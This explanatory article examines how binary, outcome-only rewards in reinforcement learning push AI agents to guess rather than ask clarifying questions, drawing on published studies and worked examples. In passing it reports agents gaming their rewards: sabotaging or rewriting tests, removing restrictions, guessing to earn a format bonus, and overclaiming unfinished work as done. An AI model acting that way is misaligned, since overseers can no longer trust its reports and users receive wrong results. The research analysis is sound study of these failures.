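# When outcome-only rewards teach AI agents to guess instead of ask

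## How agents are trained on results, and what a question can earn

An AI agent is a language model that uses tools to carry out a task over many steps. It reads files, runs commands or searches the web, then uses the results to choose its next step. Developers train many agents by reinforcement learning. The model attempts a task, a program scores the attempt, and training makes the behaviour that led to high scores more likely. Very often the score depends only on the outcome, which for a coding agent usually means whether a set of tests passes.

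A score of this kind gives no credit for a clarifying question. *Designing for Doubt* (Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) argues that training, benchmarks and product metrics all give agents an incentive to proceed even when proceeding is not justified, which it calls compliance bias. An agent with that bias will tend to fill a gap in its instructions with a guess. Extending this reasoning, we would expect agents to keep going when they should call for help, or to report unfinished work as done. Some researchers who study the problem don't blame the reward, and the disagreement is about details of how the training works.

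### From language model to agent

A language model is first trained to predict text. Developers then train it on examples of good responses (supervised fine-tuning), followed by reinforcement learning. *Rufus-Air* (Chang, Cheng et al., 2026) documents the whole sequence for one open model at Amazon, which was fine-tuned on about nine million examples and then went through seven stages of reinforcement learning, starting with mathematics and programming and moving on to agents that use tools.

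Researchers call the model in training the *policy*, because training adjusts how likely it is to take each action in a given situation. An *episode* is one complete attempt at a task, from the instruction to the scored result. *Explore More, Drift Less* (Pu, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes the loop inside an episode. At each turn the policy chooses an action, such as running a command, and the environment carries it out and shows the policy the result. The loop ends when the policy stops or reaches its limit on turns or text. The *checker*, a program that gives the end of the episode a numerical score, runs only after the loop finishes.

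The checker depends on the task, and *Rufus-Air* includes most of the common kinds. In mathematics, the checker compares the final answer with a known one. For an agent that works on a database, a script inspects the database after the episode, for instance to see whether the playlist the user wanted now exists. Web research has no such mechanical test, so a second language model, the judge, grades the answer against a reference on a scale from 0 to 1. The judge is noisy and can give the same answer different grades.

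Most of the evidence on asking comes from software engineering, where agents are graded with tests. The agent receives a code repository and a description of a bug or missing feature, and works by running commands in a sandbox, an isolated computing environment. In the training run described in *What Broke & Why* (2026), the sandbox had no internet connection, and a filter blocked dangerous commands, partly to stop the agent from "winning" by sabotaging the tests. *Sandman* (2026), an account of the sandbox service behind more than a hundred production training runs, explains that when the agent stops, the training system extracts a patch (the difference between the original code and the agent's version). The system then applies the patch in a separate grading sandbox and runs the tests there. The usual scoring rule, which *CodeLift* (Xu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) calls the "standard recipe",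 gives 1 if the patch passes every hidden test and 0 otherwise. Some hidden tests fail on the original code and should pass once the feature works. The rest, usually the large majority, already passed and must still pass.

This is an *outcome-only reward*, a training signal that depends only on the final result of an episode. It is *binary* if it is 1 for success and 0 otherwise. The checker runs on the patch, which contains only changes to the repository. Nothing the agent writes to the user affects the score, even a note such as "I had to assume the date format".

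Developers accept such a coarse signal because it works and because partial credit is hard to get right. Using the binary reward alone, Xu and colleagues raised a 30-billion-parameter model's score from 26.0% to 34.6% on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 real software issues. When they instead rewarded the agent for the fraction of tests passed, performance collapsed early in training. Most tests in a repository check things that already worked, so the agent could get most of that reward by leaving the existing code alone. A more careful weighting of the tests did beat the binary reward, at 38.3%. Chang and colleagues had a similar problem while training their search agent. They gave it a bonus for producing an answer in the right format, but withdrew the bonus after the model learned to get it by guessing without searching.

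Some real systems depart slightly from outcome-only rewards. After finding that its model sometimes kept rewriting its own tests and never submitted anything, *SWE-Master* (2026) began rescaling the reward for agents that run out of time or steps. The search agent in *Rufus-Air* loses 0.1 if it uses up its budget without giving a final answer. Neither change rewards asking for help. If anything, the search penalty discourages it, because an episode with no answer now scores lower than one with a wrong answer.

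Training on these scores commonly uses group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced. The model attempts the same task several times. GRPO takes each attempt's score, subtracts the group's average, divides by the group's standard deviation, and assigns the result to every token (word or word fragment) the model produced in that attempt. Suppose two attempts out of eight pass the tests. Every token in the two successes gets about +1.7 and becomes more likely, and every token in the six failures gets about −0.6 and becomes less likely. Any question the model asked becomes more or less likely along with the rest of its attempt, whether the question was sensible or pointless. If all eight attempts pass or all eight fail, every token gets zero and the model learns nothing from the task in that round.

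### Questions, escalations and abstentions

Three kinds of behaviour are often grouped together as "asking for help". A *clarifying question* asks the user for missing information so that the agent can continue the task. Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian give the example of a payroll agent that is told to give Sarah a bonus, but not which Sarah, how much or why. *Escalation* means passing a decision or an obstacle to a responsible person instead of settling it alone. The payroll agent escalates if it knows exactly which payment to make but sends it to a manager for approval because of the amount. *Abstention* means declining to answer or act, for example by saying "I don't know", and it ends the attempt.

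Researchers use these terms in different ways. *AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) counts a clarification request as an abstention if the agent's run ends with it. Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian use "informed abstention" for a pause that blocks the next action but leaves the task open, which includes clarifying questions and escalations but not abstention in the strict sense. Scale AI, a company that builds training data and benchmarks, uses "selective escalation" for cases where the agent asks a person for information it lacks. A reported rate of "abstention" or "escalation" therefore depends on which behaviors were counted.

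*Collaborative Human-Agent Protocol (CHAP)* (Shahid, Suttie and Black, 2026) proposes a standard for recording joint work by people and agents. The standard treats abstention and escalation as separate events, and requires that a principled refusal to decide be distinguishable from silence, a timeout or a failure. Under a binary test score, an agent that stops for a good reason before the feature works gets the same 0 as one that crashed.

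Whether a question ends the episode or gets a reply matters more for training than any of the vocabulary. In Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, a question pauses the work until the user responds, and the wait can last indefinitely, according to Anthropic's documentation page *Handle approvals and user input*. The page contrasts this with an ordinary conversational turn, in which the model finishes and waits for the next message. The same mechanism handles requests for permission, such as permission to delete files, which are escalations. Anthropic's *Seeing like an agent* (2026) adds that the developers settled on a dedicated question tool only after two other designs failed, one because it confused the model and the other because the model did not reliably follow the format.

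Training environments often have nobody to ask. One stage of *Rufus-Air* runs 3,072 episodes for every training step, too many for human users to take part in. Its coding agent has a single tool, which runs a command in the sandbox. If the agent stopped to ask a question, it would get no reply, and the tests would presumably run on whatever it had built so far.

For an agent's questions to get replies during training, developers have to add a *simulated user*, a program (usually another language model) that answers them. Li, Wu and Meng (2026) did this in *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?*, which trains a model on questions about documents and financial tables. At each turn the model can think, ask or answer. If it asks, it gets a reply from GPT-4o, an OpenAI model whose prompt contains what the user meant, and the episode continues. The model can ask up to three questions, and the episode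 ends when it answers. In one example, the user asks for a company's "operating loss carryforward amount" from a table that lists both 2018 and 2019. A model that asks for the year can then look up the right cell.

So the same question can be the last step of a failed attempt in an environment where no one replies, and can lead to success in one where someone does. An outcome-only reward gives no credit for the question itself in either environment. The question affects the reward only if a reply changes the final result.

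### The export example

In an invented example used here to compare the arguments, a coding agent is working on a web application that keeps a table of customer orders. The agent is told to "Add an export for the orders table." The instruction does not name a file format, and CSV, JSON and an Excel workbook would all be reasonable. The repository has no earlier export to copy and no documentation on the choice. This is an *underspecified task*, meaning that its instruction leaves out something the agent needs and cannot find for itself. The hidden tests, which the agent cannot read, call the new export function without naming a format and accept only one. Offering all three formats as options does not solve the problem, because the agent still has to choose the default.

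It has roughly these options:

| What the agent does | Does the work go on? | Does the user learn that the format was missing? |
|---|---|---|
| Picks a format, builds the export and does not mention the choice (a *silent guess*) | Yes, to a finished patch | No |
| Picks a format, builds the export and states the assumption in its last message | Yes, to a finished patch | Yes, afterwards |
| Asks the user which format and gets a reply | Yes, with the answer in hand | Yes, before the export exists |
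| Ends its run with the question | No | Yes |
| Passes the choice to whoever maintains the application (escalation) | Only if that person responds during the episode | Yes, if the maintainer passes it on |
| Declines the task because the format is unknown (abstention) | No | Yes |
| Stops early and reports a working export that it never built (*overclaiming*) | No | No |

A task like this may not reach training. Before training their coding agent, Chang and colleagues removed the tasks that the current model always or never solves, because GRPO learns nothing from either kind. The export task would pass that filter only if the agent sometimes guesses the right format. In an environment where nobody replies, such a filter therefore keeps underspecified tasks that a guess can sometimes solve and discards those that a guess never solves.

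### Four accounts of why agents ask too little

Researchers explain the shortage of questions in four ways, which can all be true at once. The most familiar explanation is that guessing earns a higher expected reward. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, compare language models to students in an exam that gives a point for a right answer and nothing for a blank, where guessing maximises the expected score. A competing explanation is that asking raises the reward when somebody replies, because the reply makes the tests easier to pass, so the problem is training environments with nobody in them rather than the outcome-only reward. Others accept that asking would raise the reward but think that training fails to find the behaviour. If the model never asks in its sampled attempts, there is no question to reinforce, and if it asks now and then, GRPO's shared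 score doesn't show whether the question deserved the credit. The model that Li, Wu and Meng trained had this problem at first. After supervised fine-tuning on example conversations that included clarifications, it asked about none of the ambiguous queries in their main benchmark. The last explanation gives more weight to earlier training and weak judgement. Kalai and colleagues argue that errors already arise in pretraining, before any reward exists, and *Knowing but Not Showing* (2026) reports that models which can recognise an ambiguous question still tend to answer it directly, with answer rates typically above 95%. Each explanation suggests a different fix. If the reward is the problem, developers should change the scoring, and if the empty environment is, they should add a simulated user. If training fails to find the behaviour, it needs more varied attempts or finer credit, and if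 judgement is weak, developers should teach the model to notice what is missing and act on it.

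## The case that outcome-only rewards make guessing pay

The argument that outcome-only rewards encourage guessing rests on simple arithmetic. Suppose a task gives a reward of 1 for success and 0 for anything else. A model that doesn't know the answer gets 0 if it says so, and p on average if it guesses with probability p of being right. Guessing therefore has a higher expected reward whenever the model has any chance of being right, and an equal one when it has none. The reward doesn't include the harm a wrong answer would do to a user.

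### The formal version

Kalai and colleagues state this as Observation 1 in section 4 of their 2025 paper. A question has a finite set of plausible responses, some of which are abstentions such as "I don't know". A grader is binary if it scores every response 0 or 1, scores all abstentions 0, and scores at least one other response 1. The test-taker knows that the grader is binary but not which responses it accepts, so its uncertainty is represented by a probability distribution over binary graders. Observation 1 is that, for any such distribution, an abstention never maximises the expected score.

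Every binary grader accepts at least one real answer, so the probabilities that the test-taker assigns to the real answers being accepted must add up to at least 1. The set of answers is finite, so at least one of those probabilities is above zero, and giving that answer has a higher expected score than abstaining, which always scores 0. With N possible answers, the same sum means that the most likely one has at least a 1/N chance of being accepted. In the post that announced the paper, Kalai and colleagues use the example of a stranger's birthday, where naming any date has a 1-in-365 chance of earning the point.

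The observation requires one of the available responses to be right and a test-taker that chooses responses only to maximize its expected score. The test-taker's beliefs don't have to be accurate, so an overconfident model and a well-calibrated one should both guess, though they may guess differently.

The effect appears in real models. In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, published in *Nature*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) ran two OpenAI models on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. GPT-5-mini declined to answer 63.2% of them, got 16.0% right and got 20.8% wrong. The older o4-mini declined only 2.6%, got 20.6% right and got 76.8% wrong. o4-mini scores higher on accuracy, even though it gave more than three times as many false answers.

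They then added a line to each question saying that only correct answers would earn credit, so the model should make its best guess. GPT-5-mini now declined just 1.5% of the questions. A binary score counts the result as an improvement because accuracy rose to 21.8%, slightly above o4-mini's, even though errors rose to 76.7%. The model attempted about 62 more questions in every hundred than in the first run and got about 6 more right, so its extra guesses were right a little under 10% of the time.

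### How common binary grading is

In mid-2025, Kalai and colleagues checked how ten influential benchmarks are graded. Most came from two general leaderboards, HELM Capabilities and the Open LLM Leaderboard. The others were SWE-bench and Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions. Nine of the ten use binary grading and give no credit for "I don't know".

On SWE-bench, a wrong patch and a message saying the model is unsure get the same score. The exception is WildBench, in which a language model grades responses to real user requests on a ten-point scale. Even there, an honest "I don't know" might do worse than a bluff. The rubric gives 3 or 4 points to a response that doesn't help the user solve the problem, and 5 or 6 to a fair response that contains factual errors or hallucinations.

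The survey covers a small sample of ten benchmarks, chosen for their prominence. HELM contains hundreds of evaluations, and a few of them treat "I don't know" as correct, for example when a story gives no evidence about who committed a crime. So the survey supports a claim about the scores that get the most attention, which is the claim the argument requires.

Kalai and colleagues write that binary evaluations give no credit to answers that "express uncertainty, omit dubious details, or request clarification". But the announcement cites guidelines that OpenAI, where three of the four researchers worked, had published for its own models. Under these guidelines, it is better for a model to ask for clarification than to give confident information that may be wrong.

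The paper doesn't analyse clarifying questions any further. Its formal model allows one response per question, so a request for clarification can only be a kind of abstention, because nobody can reply to it. The paper also leaves out ambiguous requests. If a user asks about phones and means landlines, an answer about cellphones doesn't fit the paper's definition of an error, which depends only on the prompt and the response.

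I think that exclusion is a less serious gap than it seems for applying the argument to underspecified tasks.

Observation 1 only requires uncertainty about what the grader accepts, so its proof applies unchanged to the export task. There, the agent doesn't know whether it faces a grader that accepts only CSV, only JSON or only an Excel workbook.

### From answers to agents

Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026) argue in *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* that agent benchmarks mostly supply complete instructions and reward only correct execution, so an agent that makes a lucky guess about a missing requirement scores the same as one that would have asked.

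A clarifying question that ends the episode without a reply gets a reward of 0. So does escalating, or handing the task back with an accurate description of what went wrong. An agent has many more options than a student in an exam, but an outcome-only reward still distinguishes between those options only by whether the final state passes. This leads to predictions about three kinds of behaviour.

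The agent should guess missing details. This is the exam argument again, with a format or a file name in place of a birthday.

The agent should also persist when something blocks it. Suppose it needs a password it doesn't have. Handing the task back earns 0, while carrying on has an expected reward of q, the chance that a further attempt ends with the tests passing. The comparison is the same at step 5 and at step 200, because an outcome-only reward doesn't penalise extra steps, and a run that hits its limit scores the same 0 as one that stopped early. So the agent should use its whole budget. If it can make the tests pass by switching off the check that blocked it, it also earns the same 1 as it would for solving the problem properly. *LHAW* (2026), which studies agents on long tasks with information missing from the instructions, mentions runs in which agents cut corners or removed restrictions.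 That observation comes from reading the runs, so it illustrates the behaviour but doesn't show that a reward caused it.

Whether we should expect outcome-only rewards to teach overclaiming depends on the checker. Suppose the agent hasn't finished the work. An honest report earns 0, and a false report of success earns f, the probability that the checker accepts it. If hidden tests run on the patch, f is 0, so both reports earn the same and we can't predict from the reward what the agent's closing message will contain. If a language model grades the agent's written answer, f can be above zero. Kalai and colleagues point out that such graders sometimes mark long, incorrect responses as correct, even in mathematics. We should therefore expect outcome-only training to teach overclaiming most directly on tasks like web research, where the written answer is graded. To expect it in coding agents,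 we must also assume that a habit learned on those tasks carries over.

### The export example in numbers

If the agent can build an export in any of the three formats without a bug, it can fail only by choosing the wrong format. Suppose it picks CSV, which the hidden tests accept 40% of the time. Guessing then earns 0.4 × 1 + 0.6 × 0 = 0.4 on average. Ending the episode with the question "Which format do you want?" earns 0.

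A chance of 40% is generous for many real tasks. The tests might also require a particular column order and a particular way of writing dates. If the agent had a 40% chance on each of three independent details, it would get all of them right only 6.4% of the time. The tasks in HiL-Bench contain three to five such gaps each. But a lower chance only narrows the gap between guessing and asking:

| Chance that the guess is right | Expected reward for guessing | Expected reward for a question that ends the episode | Wrong exports for every right one |
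|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 0.40 | 0 | 1.5 |
| 20% | 0.20 | 0 | 4 |
| 5% | 0.05 | 0 | 19 |

At 5%, the user gets nineteen wrong exports for every right one, and the reward still favours guessing.

The size of the gap does affect how fast a model would learn this. Suppose GRPO samples eight attempts at the export task, and seven guess while one ends with the question. If each guess has a 40% chance of success, at least one succeeds in about 97% of such groups. With a 5% chance, that falls to about 30%. Whenever a guess succeeds, the group's average reward rises above zero, so the attempt that ended with the question falls below average and becomes less likely. When no guess succeeds, nothing changes, so the question never scores above average. In groups with a success, failed guesses get the same negative score as the question, but successful ones get positive scores. GRPO's normalisation also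 gives successes higher scores when they are rarer. A single success out of eight gets about +2.6 per token, compared with +1.7 each when two succeed.

In the same example, an agent that picks CSV earns 0.4 whether or not it tells the user about the assumption in its last message. Either way, it earns more than it would by asking. So if agents turn out to guess silently, an outcome-only reward can explain why they guess but not why they don't tell the user.

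### What the argument assumes

The conclusion that guessing pays better than asking, and that agents will therefore learn to guess, needs four premises:

1. The question ends the episode or gets no reply. This is a choice about the training environment, and developers can change it without touching the reward, by adding a simulated user like the one that Li and colleagues used.
2. A wrong result costs no more than no result. Binary rewards satisfy this by definition. A large enough penalty for wrong answers would reverse the comparison. Some systems go further in the other direction, as *Rufus-Air* does with its penalty for search agents that never answer.
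3. Some guesses succeed. If the chance is exactly zero, a guess and a question tie at 0 and the reward doesn't favour either. Trinh and colleagues designed their benchmark to be close to this case. They rejected any gap that an agent could fill by searching or by luck, and kept a task only if their reference models passed it at most 5% of the time without a way to ask.
4. The model learns what the reward favours. Observation 1 describes an ideal test-taker that knows the scoring rule and picks the best response. A model in training gets no such description of the rule. It only becomes more likely to repeat whatever scored well among the attempts it happened to make.

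The first three are facts about the environment and the scoring, which a developer can check by reading the training code. The fourth is an empirical claim about training that the survey of benchmarks can't establish.

### Benchmarks and training rewards

One reply to Kalai and colleagues is that a benchmark score isn't a training reward. Running a model on SWE-bench doesn't change the model. A developer could train a model with a reward that gives credit for honest uncertainty and then report a binary score, and Observation 1 doesn't imply that the model would learn to guess.

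The announcement acknowledges that evaluations "do not directly cause hallucinations". It says they have their effect through developers, because accuracy-based leaderboards push developers towards building models that guess. The *Nature* article says that developers effectively optimise these scores throughout development, including when they choose data, architectures and algorithms. If two versions of a model differ mainly in how often they guess, the one that guesses more gets the higher score, and the developer keeps it.

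The article includes an experiment on this kind of choice. It applied a simple fix for hallucination to four leading models: generate two answers, check whether they agree, and decline to answer if they don't. The fix reduced wrong answers in every case, but it also cost accuracy:

| Model | Accuracy without the fix | Accuracy with the fix |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% | 61% |
| GPT-5 | 49% | 42% |
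| Grok 4 | 49% | 36% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% | 34% |

A developer who looked only at accuracy would reject the fix for all four, but the fix improved every score when each wrong answer lost one point.

This shows that the incentive on developers exists, but not how strongly they respond to it. OpenAI released GPT-5-mini even though it declines far more questions than o4-mini and scores slightly lower on SimpleQA accuracy. That release is a counterexample to the strongest version of the claim, because it shows that developers can and do consider other metrics.

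When agents learn by reinforcement on test results, the binary score is itself the training reward, so the argument doesn't depend on the developer's choices. The evidence is also more direct. *KARL* (2026) describes a pilot experiment that trained models with GRPO to answer short factual questions, with a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for anything else. The rate of abstention fell to zero early in training, while accuracy kept rising and stayed higher on other sets of questions. This is what the arithmetic above predicts.

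*To Answer or to Abstain* (2026) makes the same argument about agents that search the web, claiming that the standard binary reward "fundamentally fails to supervise the abstention action". It proposes keeping the reward at 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, but also rewarding abstention, with a larger reward on questions the model is less likely to get right.

These training results also help with a weakness in the original argument. A model might answer wrongly because the scoring rewards guessing, or because it can't retrieve the fact and doesn't realise this. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) observes that Kalai and colleagues name both causes but don't separate them empirically. In the *KARL* experiment, the model could already abstain on some questions at the start and stopped doing so under a binary reward, which is hard to attribute to a lack of ability.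 But the experiment covers only single-response factual questions, where a model that doesn't answer gives up the point. An agent that asks which format the user wants may still earn the point afterwards.

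## The case that asking pays when somebody replies

The exam argument depends on questions going unanswered. Where a user does reply, the same 0-or-1 reward can favour asking.

Wu, Galley and colleagues (2025), in *CollabLLM*, complain that most work on AI doesn't involve a user in solving the task. In one of their examples, a user asks for a function that splits a text file into words, but leaves several choices open. Response A contains a function, but it is wrong and includes steps the user didn't want. Response B contains questions about the open choices instead. Both score zero on immediate task success, since A is wrong and B contains no function. When Wu and colleagues let a simulated user reply and scored the conversation two or three turns later, B scored far higher. Their score also includes marks for efficiency and engagement, so task success may not account for the whole gap.

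### When a question is worth its cost

Whether asking raises the agent's expected reward depends on four numbers. Let *p0* be the agent's chance of success without asking, *p1* its chance after a reply, *a* the chance that a reply comes, and *c* the reward lost for each question. If no reply comes, the agent guesses.

An agent that doesn't ask earns *p0* on average. An agent that asks earns

*a* × *p1* + (1 − *a*) × *p0* − *c*

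Subtracting *p0* leaves *a*(*p1* − *p0*) − *c*, so asking pays when

*a*(*p1* − *p0*) > *c*

In *Learning Steerable Clarification Policies with Collaborative Self-play*, Berant, Chen and colleagues (2025) state the same rule for a user who always replies: the agent should ask if the question raises expected accuracy by more than the penalty for asking.

Under a strictly outcome-only reward, *c* is zero, so any chance of a useful reply favours asking. But the reward also gives the agent no reason to avoid needless questions, so developers add a penalty for asking. The reward is then no longer strictly outcome-only, although it still gives no credit for the act of asking.

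In the export example, a guess succeeds 40% of the time. Suppose a reply raises this only to 90%, because users are sometimes vague and agents sometimes misread them. Suppose also that asking reduces the reward by 0.05. Asking then gives a higher expected reward than guessing when *a* × 0.5 is more than 0.05, which means users reply more than 10% of the time. The table keeps *c* at 0.05 and changes the other numbers.

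| Situation | *p0* | *p1* | *a* | Net gain from asking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The user always replies | 0.40 | 0.90 | 1 | +0.45 |
| The user replies half the time | 0.40 | 0.90 | 0.5 | +0.20 |
| The user replies one time in ten | 0.40 | 0.90 | 0.1 | 0 |
| Nobody replies | 0.40 | 0.90 | 0 | −0.05 |
| The instruction already names the format | 0.90 | 0.90 | 1 | −0.05 |
| The format is easy to guess | 0.87 | 0.90 | 1 | −0.02 |
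| The question uses up steps the agent needed | 0.40 | 0.42 | 1 | −0.03 |

The last row covers step limits. An agent near its limit may learn the right format but run out of steps to build the export, losing most of the benefit of the reply.

The 10% threshold assumes that the agent can still guess after an unanswered question, losing only the penalty *c* for asking. If an unanswered question instead ends the episode with a score of 0, asking earns *a* × *p1* − *c*, and beats guessing only when the reply rate *a* is above (0.40 + 0.05) / 0.90, or 50%.

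### A game in which every question gets a true answer

Khebour and Krishnaswamy (2026), in *When to Ask, When to Answer*, built a small environment where these quantities are easy to compute. In each dialogue, taken from a shopping dataset, a customer refers to an item, for instance with "How highly rated is that one?", and the assistant must work out which item the customer means. The assistant sees the dialogue and a numbered list of candidates with their brands, prices, sizes, reviews and positions, but not their colours. At each turn it can name an item, which ends the episode, or ask about one of eleven attributes, such as the brand or whether the item is in the left half of the scene. It can ask at most three questions, which a scripted user answers truthfully.

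A right answer earns +1, a wrong answer earns −1, and each question subtracts 0.1. With two candidates, a guess is worth 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × (−1) = 0 on average, and one decisive question followed by the right answer is worth 1 − 0.1 = 0.9. The −1 doesn't deter guessing the way an exam's error penalty does, because the assistant can't abstain. It only doubles the gap in reward between a right and a wrong answer, so a deduction of 0.1 per question in this game is equivalent to *c* = 0.05 in the export example.

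Of the test set's 2,483 episodes, 1,701 need no question, 550 need one, and 232 need two or more or can't be resolved at all. Khebour and Krishnaswamy prompted Qwen2.5, an open 7-billion-parameter model, to ask exactly one question in every episode. Although two-thirds of those questions were unnecessary, the model's average reward was 0.684, compared with 0.584 when it was prompted never to ask.

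They then compared the model's natural behaviour with four ways of training it:

| Method | Questions per episode | Correct answers | Average reward | Stops after the right number of questions, on two-question episodes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 0.79 | 78.2% | 0.486 | 4.9% |
| Imitation | 0.43 | 99.0% | 0.938 | 89.1% |
| GRPO (mean of five runs) | 0.39 | 98.3% | 0.926 | 70.2% |
| ArCHer (mean of five runs) | 0.40 | 97.9% | 0.918 | 64.7% |
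| BACE (mean of five runs) | 0.43 | 99.2% | 0.940 | 85.3% |

The untrained model, told only that it was a shopping assistant, asked many questions at the wrong times and would have earned more reward by never asking. It asked on 51.9% of the episodes that needed no question and on only 26.1% of the ambiguous ones. Few of its questions were clarifications. On a smaller development set, 234 of the 368 opening replies that counted as questions were offers to do something, such as add an item to the cart, and 6 asked which item the customer meant.

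Khebour and Krishnaswamy trained the imitation model to copy a program they wrote, which is given the right item and always asks about the attribute that best splits the remaining candidates. The trained model asked a question in every ambiguous episode and in none of the others.

GRPO started from that imitation model and trained on the game's reward. Most of its shortfall comes from one of the five runs, which differ only in random seed. That run stopped asking second questions after about 8,000 of its 11,035 training episodes. By the end, it answered after a single question on 84% of the episodes that needed more, and its reward was 0.881. The other four runs average about 0.937, almost the same as imitation. The failing run had no reward incentive to stop asking, because with two candidates left, a guess is worth 0 and another decisive question is worth 0.9, no matter how many questions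 the agent has already asked.

In one episode, a customer asks about the sizes of some jackets, and eight candidates fit. The imitation model asks about the brand (leaving five), then the left or right half of the scene (leaving two), then the top or bottom half (leaving one), and answers correctly. A GRPO-trained model from a different run stops after the first two questions and picks the wrong one of the two remaining jackets.

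The paper is inconsistent about how badly GRPO can fail. It reports that every run kept asking, and the test-set results are consistent with that. But on the development set, a score for asking at the right times averages 0.800 across the five runs with a standard deviation of 0.447, which is what four perfect runs and one that never asked would produce. If the development figures are right, one of the five runs stopped asking even though the reward strongly favoured asking.

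ArCHer is a reinforcement-learning method that also trains a critic, a model that estimates how much reward each action will lead to. It too tended to stop one question short. BACE, which Khebour and Krishnaswamy designed, avoids this by leaving the imitation model unchanged. That model proposes one question and one answer at each turn, and a small trained chooser picks between them. To start training the chooser, the researchers took 150 training episodes, copied the environment at each decision point, and played out both options to measure the reward from each, which gave them both sides of the inequality directly. After a full training run, all five versions scored 0.940 or 0.941 and followed nearly the same rule of asking while more than one candidate remains. Shorter runs were less stable, and one swung between asking and not asking and ended at 0.836 on the development set.

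All of these reinforcement-learning runs began with a model that already asked when it should. The study is therefore evidence that a reward based on the answer, minus a small penalty per question, can preserve a habit of asking when replies are reliable, but it doesn't test whether such a reward can create the habit. The game also makes it easy to decide whether to ask a first question, because an unambiguous episode lists just one candidate. After imitating only 150 episodes, the model was almost perfect at deciding when to ask, and further data mainly improved what it did after the first question.

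### Scoring the result of a conversation

*SWEET-RL* (Zhou, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) includes a programming environment that is closer to the export task. The agent must write a Python function of up to 50 lines from its signature and a rough description that leaves out conditions and edge cases. It has up to ten rounds with a simulated collaborator, a language model that has access to the reference code. The collaborator explains whatever the agent asks about but writes no code. The only reward is a 1 or 0 at the end, determined by ten hidden tests.

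Zhou and colleagues also had models write the function straight away, which gives rough estimates of *p0* and *p1*. GPT-4o solved 16.2% of the tasks without a conversation and 40.4% after one. Llama-3.1-8B, a much smaller open model, went from 6.9% to 22.4%. If each question lowered the reward by 0.05, as in the export example, GPT-4o's gain of 24 points would outweigh the penalty for four questions, but not five.

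They then trained the smaller model on 15,000 recorded conversations. Fine-tuning it on the successful ones raised its success rate from 22.4% to 28.2%. A method that contrasts conversations with higher and lower final scores raised it to 34.4%. Their own method, SWEET-RL, which adds a critic that is given the reference solution and scores each turn, raised it to 40.4%. Training on final scores alone therefore gave about two-thirds as much improvement as SWEET-RL. These gains don't establish that the model asked more questions, because asking better ones or writing better code would also raise the success rate. The recorded conversations also came from a model that was already talking to the collaborator.

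Berant and colleagues measured how often their model asked. In their environment, the assistant receives an ambiguous question and talks with a simulated user who knows the intended meaning. The assistant can answer directly, answer several interpretations at once, or ask one clarifying question first. Its reward is the accuracy of the final answer on a 100-point scale, minus a penalty for asking and for each word in the answer. The prompt states both penalties, and the penalty for asking is 0, 2 or 20 points. For each query, they sampled 192 conversations, found the sequence of actions with the highest average reward at each pair of penalties, and fine-tuned the assistant on the best examples of that sequence.

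They used two datasets. AmbigQA contains general-knowledge questions, and PACIFIC contains questions about financial documents and tables. On ambiguous questions, the results were:

| | AmbigQA | PACIFIC |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained model's accuracy when it always answers directly | 14.3 | 52.3 |
| Untrained model's accuracy when it always asks first | 16.3 | 62.7 |
| How often the model asks when only prompted | 67% | 18% |
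| How often it asks after training | 40% | 43% |
| How often the best choice in hindsight is to ask | 36% | 43% |

In the first two rows, a reply adds about 2 points on AmbigQA and more than 10 on PACIFIC. The gain is smaller on AmbigQA because the model often doesn't know the answer even once it knows what the user means, while on PACIFIC the answer is in the document. Training lowered the rate of questions on the dataset where the model had been asking too much and raised it on the one where it had been asking too little, bringing both close to the best rate in hindsight. The trained model also asked less as the stated penalty for asking rose, including at penalties it hadn't seen in training. *Learning Through Dialogue Interactions by Asking Questions* (Li, Miller and colleagues, 2016) had found the same response in a film-question bot that earned +1 or −1 for its answer and lost between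 0 and 2 for a question.

The PACIFIC result is the best evidence here that replies are the deciding factor. The reward gave no credit for clarifying questions, and asking them lowered it on average, yet the model came to ask more than twice as often. Even on unambiguous questions, the rate rose from 5% to 21%. The model already asked occasionally before training, so it always had some clarifying questions to learn from.

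Agents that use tools can get the same kind of training on tau-bench, a benchmark of customer-service conversations with a simulated customer. According to *Lost in Simulation* (2026), an attempt succeeds only if the final database matches the one correct outcome and the agent has told the customer everything the task requires. The agent has to get information from the customer, so *p0* should be low. *MUA-RL* (2025) applies reinforcement learning to agents that talk to users in this way and tests them on tau-bench. *Not Every User Says It All* (2026) trains on 80 retail tasks from tau-bench's successor, with an open OpenAI model as the customer, a limit of 45 agent messages, and the binary database check as the reward. A higher score could again come from better tool use as easily as from more questions.

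### Paying for the question as well

Several other projects trained models with simulated users and saw large changes in behaviour, but they also rewarded the conversation itself.

In *UserRL*, Qian, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained small models with GRPO in five simulated environments where rewards can arrive at any turn. In one, the agent books travel for a user with unstated preferences. That environment comes from *UserBench* (2025), which gives 0.2 for successfully drawing out a preference and 1.0 for the best final choice. The smaller model's last reward-earning turn moved from about turn 2 to turn 6 on average, so it was making use of much longer conversations. It had up to 16 turns, with no penalty for using them.

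In the same project, Qian and colleagues found that per-turn rewards can punish useful questions. In a guessing game, a question that narrows the possibilities earns nothing by itself. Training collapsed when they scored each turn only on its own reward, but it worked when every turn shared in the score of the whole conversation, as in ordinary GRPO. In that respect, a reward for the final result is better for clarifying questions than a carelessly designed reward for each step.

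Wu and colleagues included a language-model judge's score for how interactive a conversation was in the reward, along with a penalty for length. They trained on coding conversations and tested on a separate set of questions about short texts. Their model asked for clarification on 53% of the ambiguous questions, up from 16% before training, and on 28% of the clear ones, up from 10%. The increase can't be attributed to scoring results, because the reward also included the judge's score.

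Acikgoz, Oh and colleagues (2025), in *SpeakRL*, went further and left task success out of the reward. A judge scored the quality of each clarifying question, and the model received extra reward for using the right format. Its success rate on a set of booking conversations rose from 25.6% to 46.2%. They chose this design partly because they were unsure whether simple outcome rewards could teach an agent to ask meaningful questions consistently.

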